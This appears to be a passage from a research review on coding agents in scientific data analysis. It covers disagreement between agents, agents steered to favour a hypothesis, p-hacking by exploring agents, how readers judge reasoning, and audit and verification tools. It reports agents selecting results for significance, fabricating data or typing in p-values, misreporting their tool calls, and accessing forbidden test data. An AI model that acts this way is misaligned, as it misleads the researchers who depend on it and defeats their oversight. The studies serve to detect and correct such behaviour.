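Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, about 7 billion rows covering 2015 to 2024. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool; 100 used Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Unlike Bertran and colleagues, Gao and Xiao let the agents choose what to measure, so some of their disagreement is over what the question means.

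The clearest case is trading volume, where agents that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, and the price rose. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents.

Other disagreements had no such simple source. For market efficiency, the most important choices each explained only about 17% of the variation. One of these choices was purely computational. Agents that used the absolute value of a correlation typically found an upward trend of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a downward trend of 0.6%.

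The model influenced the choice of measure. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. In a check with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Running one model many times can therefore give a misleading impression of consensus.

All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative changes that 58% of human teams had used on similar questions. Gao and Xiao may have encouraged this by asking the agents for an average change per year.

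Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the disagreement among the agents. Written reviews from other agents led 42% of them to change their measure but barely reduced the disagreement. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread by 80% to 99% within the measures on which agents converged. Much of this narrowing was imitation. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

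### Running the alternatives systematically

Because repeated runs mostly produced the same choices, Gao and Xiao developed what they call agentic multiverse analysis. A multiverse analysis runs many defensible specifications and reports all the results. In their version, one agent reproduces a published result, and another then lists the choices behind it. A third agent rejects invalid options and decides how to calculate the p-values before anyone sees an estimate. Other agents run the remaining specifications and check the code.

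They applied this to ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates for $28 to $96 per study. A conclusion "survives" in a specification if the effect has the published direction and a p-value below 0.05. Counting only the main result where a study had two, the published direction held in at least 93% of specifications for six of the ten studies. The conclusion survived in a much smaller share, from 0% to 78%. In five studies, the authors' own data contradicted a specific assurance they had made, such as that one choice did not affect the result.

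These shares don't show whether a conclusion is true. In one study, the conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications (47%), but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

The shares also depend on which model lists the choices. For another study, the surviving share was 10% in the main analysis but 46% when an OpenAI model repeated the whole procedure, because that model never proposed controlling for an existing trend. The two models reached the same verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements came from the method of calculating p-values, which specialists can also disagree about.

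### Decisions that a fixed list misses

Balaji and colleagues identified analysts' decisions from their code rather than from a list of choices, which tends to cover the decisions that people expect to matter. They used 204 of Bertran and colleagues' runs on the referee data, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and analyses by 19 of the original human teams. Language models extracted 3,946 decisions from the scripts and grouped them into 317 forks, points at which an analyst must choose one of several mutually exclusive options.

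Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in the same runs using a list of 21 types of choice, but a third of 1,120 decisions did not fit. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the forks that analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the list they used for comparison. They give suppressing warnings globally as an example of a decision that such lists can miss.

Most of the 317 forks came up rarely or had one dominant option. To find the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated the effective number of options, $1/\sum s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the share of analyses that took option $i$. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Only 17 forks scored above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

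The fork most strongly associated with the verdict was how the analyst calculated standard errors. How the analyst handled players without a skin-tone rating was also clearly associated with it. Readers are probably less likely to question either choice than the choice of control variables. However, these are only associations, and the choices often occur together. The 36 forks in this part of the study also predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts on held-out data.

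Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, though this estimate roughly doubled when a different model read the reports. The number of forks also varied, from about 281 to 317, when the researchers repeated the grouping on the same input. The common forks were much more stable than the rare ones.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small omission can matter. The study asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, both agents succeeded. With only the written methods, they exactly matched at most about 1% of the coefficients, although they got the direction and significance right for 69% and 78%. The published study had left out four decisions about the sample, including how to handle the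 value 999,996 in the income data, which marked people who had not answered. An agent that missed this would treat 999,996 as those people's income.

### From estimates to a verdict

After running its specifications, an agent must state whether the results support the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues studied this step using the immigration data that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, and each completed 20 runs per prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex produced 18, most of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

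A second prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. A third told it to try several defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with that hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive verdicts, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Supportive verdicts, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Supportive verdicts, told to favour the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
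| Estimates significantly in favour, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Estimates significantly in favour, told to favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 24.7% |

The stated belief had no clear effect on the estimates or the verdicts, though twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. This agrees with the modest effect of expectations that Bertran and colleagues found. It is also mildly reassuring for cases where a surgeon remarks that the new procedure should do better.

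The instruction to favour the hypothesis changed nearly all of Claude Code's verdicts but moved its estimates much less, so comparing only the estimates would have shown little sign of the instruction. Codex's verdicts hardly changed, so the result may not apply to other agents. The instruction may still have affected Codex's estimates, because the share that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's specifications, but fewer contrary results also favour the hypothesis. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the fall could be due to chance.

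The main explanation given for Claude Code's change is that many of its plans lacked an explicit decision rule. Such a rule sets in advance what counts as support for the hypothesis, for example at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Eleven plans contained an explicit rule under the neutral prompt, and eight under the instruction. Of the 12 runs without one under the instruction, at least 10 ended in a verdict supporting the hypothesis.

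The reported counts suggest that missing rules were only part of the reason. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, and both supportive verdicts came from runs without one. Under the instruction, 18 runs supported the hypothesis. At most 12 of those could have lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported the hypothesis.

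Some of those rules were easy to satisfy. One run decided that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction. The estimates came from overlapping data, so one chance pattern could have pushed many of them the same way. Getting 16 or more by chance could therefore be more likely than the roughly 1 in 1,500 expected if the directions were independent coin tosses. Another run treated a p-value of 0.10 as support.

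Claude Code was roughly following the prompt, so these verdicts are not evidence that it favours hypotheses without being told to. But a colleague who reads only the conclusion could be misled, because they would not know about the instruction.

### Searching for a significant result

An agent can also search for a favourable result without being told to support a particular hypothesis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants of an employment programme that had no effect. The data included nine outcomes, each measured twice. In the prompt, they asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study and encouraged it to explore.

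On simulated data with no effects, four agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less between 54% and 98% of the time. A single test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. An agent that tested all 18 outcome measurements once and reported the smallest p-value would get a significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Reaching 88% would take about 41 independent tests, or more if they were correlated. Rates this high suggest that agents tried different subgroups or statistical models as well as different outcomes.

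Exploring data for ideas is legitimate, and the agents were invited to do it in their prompt, but it is a mistake to read the p-value as if the agent had chosen the test beforehand. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

They propose a correction based on how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. If the reported p-value is $p$, then

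$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p \times \lambda(p), \qquad \lambda(p) = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent selects this analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most } p)}{\Pr(\text{agent selects this analysis})}$$

where both probabilities assume that there is no real effect. If the agent would choose the same analysis whatever the result, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

One of their simulations makes the size of the correction easy to see. A simple program tests six independent outcomes. It reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so

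$$p_{\text{corrected}} = 0.2p + 0.8\left[1 - (1-p)^6\right]$$

A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.22, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.049. The program's reported p-value therefore has to be about 0.01 or lower for the result to count as significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

For a real agent, nobody knows the formula, but researchers can rerun the agent to estimate $\lambda$. They first draw many small random samples from the original data and run the agent's finished code on each. They then sort the samples by whether that analysis gives a p-value at most as large as the reported one. Finally, they restart the agent with the original prompt on samples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If these shares are $a_1$ in the favourable group and $a_0$ in the other, the corrected value is

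$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

Suppose an agent reports $p = 0.03$ and chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but only 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is then about 0.07. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

Agents differed in how much they selected analyses by their results. When asked for the most compelling result in a well-known data set on minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same specification. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, so its stated intention was a poor guide to how it selected results.

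*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) proposes a different measure. As Gunsilius and colleagues describe it, agents are rerun on the same data with contrasting prompts, and the measure is how extreme the reported estimate is among all the estimates they produce. This can identify an unusual estimate, but the result depends on which prompts are included. Adding a strongly anti-immigration prompt could make an extreme anti-immigration estimate look ordinary.

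Gunsilius and colleagues' correction needs hundreds of reruns in some of their simulations, and it works poorly if the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, as can happen with a vague request. It does not account for a researcher who reads the first result and rewrites the prompt. It also does not address confounding, so a corrected p-value from the pooled kidney-stone patients would still be based on a misleading comparison.

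The correction also assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and correctly judges whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent". It is less demanding than trusting the agent's reasons for choosing the analysis, because someone can compare the reported analysis with the code. If the analyst is a weaker model, they recommend having a stronger one review the matches.

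## How readers judge an answer when they see the reasoning

Readers of an AI-produced analysis usually read some accompanying text before deciding whether to accept the conclusion. That text may be the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote after it had the answer. It could help readers find a mistake or just make the answer more convincing.

### What current products display

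No setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no thinking text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers receive a summary only if they ask for one. Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models.

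OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, says the company shows only summaries of its models' reasoning for safety. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

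People can run open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, on their own computers and read everything the models write. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full text of the reasoning.

These rules are for developers, and an application built on a model may show its users less. A scientist using an agent built on Claude or GPT may therefore see all its code and outputs but only a summary of its reasoning, or no reasoning at all.

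### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an answer. The researchers wanted people who knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they recruited high school graduates online, 25 for each display. Each person saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

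One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one of these: DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after the answer had been generated.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
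| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People accepted more right answers when they saw the full chain of thought than when they saw no reasoning, but they accepted wrong answers equally often in both cases. The figures therefore support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces increase acceptance only when the answer is right, not when it is wrong. Judging by the difference in the last column, the full chain of thought also helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for and against did, although according to the abstract only the latter helps.

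Showing the chain of thought mainly led people to accept more right answers, while showing arguments for and against an answer also led them to reject more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters more to a scientist who would rather repeat a good analysis than publish a bad one.

Both effects are uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two displays has a standard error of about 7 points, and probably more because each person made several judgments. The 15-point rise in the share of right answers accepted is only about two standard errors from zero, and the 7-point fall for wrong answers is about one.

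The experiment also used far more wrong answers than a good model would give on most tasks. If one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates, about 7% of the answers they accepted with a full chain of thought would be wrong, compared with 9% of those they accepted with no reasoning. They would still accept more than half of the wrong answers, and might accept more if they got used to the model being right.

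Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full chains of thought, although a different model wrote the arguments without seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When people called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

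Palod and colleagues conclude that people get worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing. But participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Either way, readers' feeling that they understood the reasoning did not reliably indicate whether the answer was right.

### What a summary can lose

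One of the problems asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought gives a shortcut for integrals of this form, derives it to check whether it is always valid, and then works through the remaining integral step by step. The summary states the shortcut without the derivation and replaces the rest with "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader of the summary would have to redo the work to find a mistake.

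The summary also adds a mistake. The chain of thought correctly describes the limits of the integral as symmetric, but the summary wrongly describes the integrand as symmetric. A reader who noticed this might reject a correct answer because of an error the reasoning model didn't make. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the summaries in current products may well be more accurate, but any short summary leaves out most of the steps a reader could check.

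### Which planted errors readers catch

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted mistakes in written reasoning to see which ones people notice. A model judged whether the behaviour in a situation, presented in text and an image, was morally acceptable, and explained its verdict. The researchers left some explanations unchanged and altered each of the others in one way, by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The workers then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgments.

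| Planted error | Reported an error | Average trust | Reported no error and rated agreement or trust at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 | not applicable |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

These rates probably overstate how often people noticed the planted error. People also reported errors in 15.5% of the unchanged explanations, and nobody had to say where the error was. If the same share of people would have reported an error anyway, only about 28% noticed the omission and 63% noticed the contradiction. Some may also have reported an error because they disagreed with the verdict.

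Omissions are hard to notice because there is no faulty sentence to find, so the reader has to know what should have been there. By contrast, a contradiction involves two statements that a reader can compare, and an invented detail conflicts with the picture or the description. Readers may also assume, sometimes correctly, that the writer left out a step because it was obvious. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their omissions may not have seemed like errors.

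The same errors are common in unedited reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* reports that omissions were the most frequent error in six models' explanations. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which tested 95 models on medical text, identifies omitted information and invented content as the two main failures.

When people missed an error, their trust averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 average for unchanged explanations. Among people who reported an error, it averaged 1.99. All three averages are below the middle of the scale. The researchers did not control who noticed the error, and people who liked the verdict may have looked less carefully, so the results don't show that noticing an error caused the lower trust.

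People missed omissions more often, which mostly explains why omissions look especially persuasive in the last column of the table. Among people who missed the error, about 45% gave a rating of at least 5 when it was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction, and 39% when it was an invented detail.

Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording ("might", "perhaps") and 40.5% of those with confident wording ("definitely", "clear"), while average trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include explanations without a planted error, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms.

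Models given the same question as the workers also detected omissions less often than other errors. Asking one model specifically about missing premises raised its detection rate for omissions from 31% to 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the unchanged explanations. A prompt that described several kinds of error worked better, with 79% of omissions detected and false alarms on 20% of unchanged explanations.

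### Formats that help readers find the faulty step

The way a model lays out its reasoning can also affect whether people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for the faulty step.

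| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Smaller questions answered in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Chain whose answer won a vote among five | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| No request for steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

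People preferred a plan followed by a solution, but they caught far more of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. These two formats can be compared fairly directly because the errors in both were in arithmetic and logic problems. The two formats that used smaller questions or a general template also had errors in factual problems, so their detection rates are less comparable with the rest.

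The false alarm rates are less certain. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so each format got about 50 judgments, split between correct and faulty solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would be only two and five people out of 26.

The 95.5% figure is also unlikely to apply to a real analysis. The solutions averaged about four steps, and each faulty one contained a single mistake. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some faulty, so they could notice when two solutions disagreed. A scientist who reads one long trace can't make that comparison. The most serious mistake in the trace may also be a missing step, a type of error that Lim and colleagues did not include.

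Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who can find a wrong number may still not know which steps deserve the most attention. Language models had similar trouble identifying the steps that changed an answer.

### Checking and persuasion

Advocates of showing the reasoning say it gives readers something to check. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2025) makes this case for medicine, where a chain of thought would let clinicians scrutinize a recommendation and eventually trust it. The planted-error experiments support the claim about scrutiny when the text contains a visible mistake. If a model writes that 192 of 263 is 83%, a reader can divide the numbers and find that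 it is 73%.

A reader who has checked every visible step may trust the conclusion more than the evidence justifies. Suppose a surgeon receives an analysis that pools all kidney-stone patients and recommends Treatment B. Every figure is right, so the surgeon will find the problem only by noticing that the analysis never mentions stone size. A full chain of thought could help if the model considered stone size and rejected it, but a summary might omit that part.

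Arguments for and against an answer could also reveal a missing variable, because the model has to look for reasons the answer might be wrong. This benefit is speculative, since Palod and colleagues did not test answers that depended on an omission. In the integral problem, where the answer was right, the argument against it mostly consisted of mistakes someone could have made, with no claim that the model had made them. Readers who recognize that such objections are weak may become more confident in a correct answer, but others may reject it.

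The persuasive effect may also depend on the task. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. This is stronger evidence of persuasion than the entrance exam experiment, and it suggests that readers benefit more from something they can check the answer against than from a fluent argument for it.

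### From recruited readers to scientists

Scientists have more relevant knowledge than most participants in these studies, but the results may still be relevant to them. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem before showing them the answer. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Shown with the answer | Said they knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Said they could not solve it |
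|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full chain of thought | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no reasoning or only a summary. This could mean that a long text distracts people who can judge for themselves, but the groups may have been very small. For example, 61.5% could be 8 of 13 judgments.

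A scientist reading an agent's analysis is probably most like the people in the middle column, who could do the analysis themselves but have not yet done it. That is often why the scientist asked the agent. People in that group judged correctly more often with the full chain of thought than with the summary, which is what most commercial products show. The difference is about 10 points, but people placed themselves in these groups, so it is only weak evidence for showing scientists the full text.

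Studies of experts mostly measure how good the reasoning is. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, describes an evaluation in which clinicians rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Responses shorter than 5,000 characters were much more likely to be correct, while longer ones often reflected uncertainty or justified a wrong conclusion. A clinician might treat length as a warning, but difficult cases probably also lead to longer reasoning. These ratings do not show whether seeing the reasoning makes a clinician more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

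Measuring that would require giving experts the same correct and incorrect analyses with and without the reasoning. For data analysis, the errors should include poorly chosen methods as well as wrong arithmetic. A statistician would probably notice the missing stone sizes more often than an online worker would, because looking for confounders is part of the job. A surgeon who relies on the agent for statistics may be no more likely to notice than the online worker, despite knowing far more medicine than the statistician.

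## Ways to check an AI-produced analysis

A surgeon who receives an agent's analysis of the kidney-stone patients can rerun the code, have another model inspect the work, or ask the same question with altered data. These checks catch different errors, but an analysis that wrongly pools the patients would pass several of them.

### Rerunning the code and tracing the numbers

The most basic check is to rerun the agent's code on the original data in an empty workspace, compare the new outputs with the saved ones, and trace every number in the agent's report to an output. This catches numbers that the agent invented, miscopied or took from an earlier version of the analysis. It takes minutes for a small table but can take hours for a large study. It misses invented values that the code itself writes into a results file, because rerunning the code reproduces them. The checker can expose those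 by changing some of the input data and seeing whether the results change.

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system that saves the information needed for this check. Its agents use MRI scans and clinical records to test hypotheses about patients, such as whether a certain heart disease reduces the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Each run saves a plan, the organ outlines drawn on the scans, the code, the statistics and a verdict.

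With GPT-5.2, 86.6% of the runs produced what the researchers call independently verifiable output, which only means that they reported the type of test, the sample sizes, the effect size and the p-value. The measure doesn't involve rerunning the analysis, so a run would count even if all four were wrong. A single script by GPT-5.2, without the rest of the system, reached 81.2%.

VERITAS also checks the verdict against the statistics with a fixed rule that the agents can't influence. The rule labels a hypothesis "supported" if the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect has the predicted direction. If the result is not significant, the label is "refuted" when power (the chance that the study would detect an effect of a chosen size) is at least 80%, and "underpowered" otherwise. One comparison of 13 patients with 86 had only 38% power, so finding no significant difference was very weak evidence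 against the hypothesis.

A rule like this can catch an agent that claims support that its own numbers don't provide, but someone has to choose the effect size used to calculate power. With 30 patients in each of two groups, power is 48% for a medium effect and 86% for a large one, so that choice can determine whether the same non-significant result is labeled "underpowered" or "refuted".

On the five hypotheses that needed the most advanced statistics, single-model versions gave the right verdict up to 92% of the time, although none of their runs produced statistics that led to that verdict. All five hypotheses were true, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. A reader could have found this problem by tracing the verdicts back to the statistics, but not by scoring the verdicts alone.

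Stoffl and colleagues also scanned the code for signs of fabrication. In 3.6% of cases, the code VERITAS wrote with GPT-5.2 generated mock or random data. Another 15.0% had a "literal p", which the paper defines inconsistently. In one place it means writing the 0.05 threshold into the code, which is normal practice, and in another it means typing in the p-value instead of computing it, which is fabrication.

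Rerunning the code can't detect a badly chosen comparison, such as one that pools the kidney-stone patients.

### Comparing the agent's account with an independent log

An agent's description of what it did can also be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes keeping two records of each run. In the first, the agent writes down why it took each step, what it found and which tools it used. Separate programs create the second by logging every tool request, shell command and file change, and the agent cannot edit these logs.

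After the run, a script compares the agent's report of its tool calls with the log and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score reflects calls the agent reported but never made, calls it made but didn't report, and calls where the reported tool differs from the logged one. The script also compares the inputs to each call. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

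Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to test this method but report no results, so nobody can yet say how many discrepancies it would find. The method also works only if someone sets up the logging before the run.

The comparison can show what an agent did but not why, because two agents can make the same call for different reasons. With the kidney-stone data, the log could show that the agent opened the file with the stone sizes, but not why it then pooled the patients. The log could also help a checker find specifications that the agent tried but didn't report. But a script that fits ten regressions may appear in the log as a single command, so the checker would also need every version of the script.

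### Verifying each step

Other checks take place while an analysis is still in progress. In an early example from mathematics, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Such models are often called process reward models, or step verifiers.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three general step verifiers on data analysis. An agent wrote several solutions to each question, and each verifier picked one. With 16 solutions to choose from, the verifier ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but taking the most common answer without a verifier worked at least as well.

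The verifiers often missed what Qiu and colleagues call silent errors, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The program saved an image without an error message, and the verifier marked the step correct, but the zone wasn't on the map. The verifiers also penalized harmless errors, such as a wrong guess at a column name, where the agent learns something about the file from the error message and can try again.

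Qiu and colleagues trained a small verifier, DataPRM, which can run code to inspect the data and treats correctable mistakes differently from fatal ones. They report that using it to choose among solutions improved results by 7.21% on one benchmark and 11.28% on another.

*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a supervising model check the agent's files at regular intervals and again before the agent finishes. In one task, an agent had to classify 158,538 voice clips. A wrong file path made every clip load as silence, so the agent's program gave all of them the same label without producing an error. The supervisor detected that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, found the wrong path in the code and gave the agent instructions to fix it.

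The supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts with 19 criteria, such as whether the agent has compared its first model with a stronger type, and can add others for each task. On 38 prediction competitions, supervision raised an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's average attempt from the 51st to the 61st percentile of the leaderboard. The abstract reports a larger gain of 24.5 points, but this includes the benefit of keeping the agent's files between attempts. The larger figure is also based on the best of five attempts, chosen by competition score, which a scientist with new data couldn't do.

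Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from catching errors. The supervisor is a different model that also suggests what to try next, and its running time didn't count against the agent's limit. The competitions also reward accurate predictions, whereas the surgeon wants to know which treatment works better. A supervisor would probably catch the pooling error only if its criteria included checking whether the two groups of patients differed before treatment.

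### Audit agents

An audit agent checks the claims in a report against the record of the run, usually after the work is finished. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code so that such an agent can search them. They tested auditing on projects that classified variable stars, using reports from DiscoveryAgent, the research agent Kosmos, and a coding agent run in a loop. They took 50 claims from each system, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections of claims.

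They scored the auditors with F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With precision $P$ (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall $R$ (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged),

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When GPT-5.6-Sol audited DiscoveryAgent's work with the full record, its average F1 was 0.965, which would require precision and recall of at least 93% each. When the auditor saw only the report, F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor was missing most of the false claims. Even a strong model can't tell that a plausible number is false without something to compare it with.

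Auditors did less well with the records of the other two systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. One falsified claim raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary they consulted referred to another file for the true value. In another case, the report was missing its original warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate a model. All three auditors missed this, which suggests that they, like human readers, have trouble noticing omissions.

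Queen and colleagues designed one of the three systems, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also point out that the test measures whether auditors can find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. If an agent pools the kidney-stone patients and reports this accurately, its report matches the record even if pooling was a mistake.

An audit agent can find deeper problems when asked to redo the analysis. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent reported that certain genes were especially suitable as drug targets. With an audit agent's help, the researchers found that the pattern weakened once they controlled for how thoroughly scientists had already described each gene, a confounder the original run had not accounted for. In another project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was not supposed to access. The researchers returned to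 an earlier checkpoint and reran the later work.

Audit agents may also help people find errors. Eight reviewers had one hour to examine a paper that contained deliberate mistakes. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 of them, and the four who also had an audit agent and the full record found 3.50. The abstract reports this as a 14-fold difference, but the first group found only one mistake in total, and the ratio would have been 7 if they had found one more. The difference is still large, although it could come from the fuller record as much as from the agent.

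Queen and colleagues call DiscoveryAgent expensive. An audit also needs a complete record, so it works best when someone plans for it before the analysis starts.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Scientists sometimes use a language model to produce the data itself, for example by classifying survey comments. They can then reword the prompt until the classifications support their hypothesis and report only that prompt. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish a plan before they collect data, does not prevent this because they can test different prompts before publishing the plan.

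Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, publish the prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This makes it harder to pick a prompt for the result it produces, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't available yet, and a prompt that exploits one model's quirks often fails on the next.

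They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models received records of what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and selected the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. The researchers tried eleven configurations, which varied the prompt and settings. A configuration "hacked" a model if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or selected the second day at least 53% of the time.

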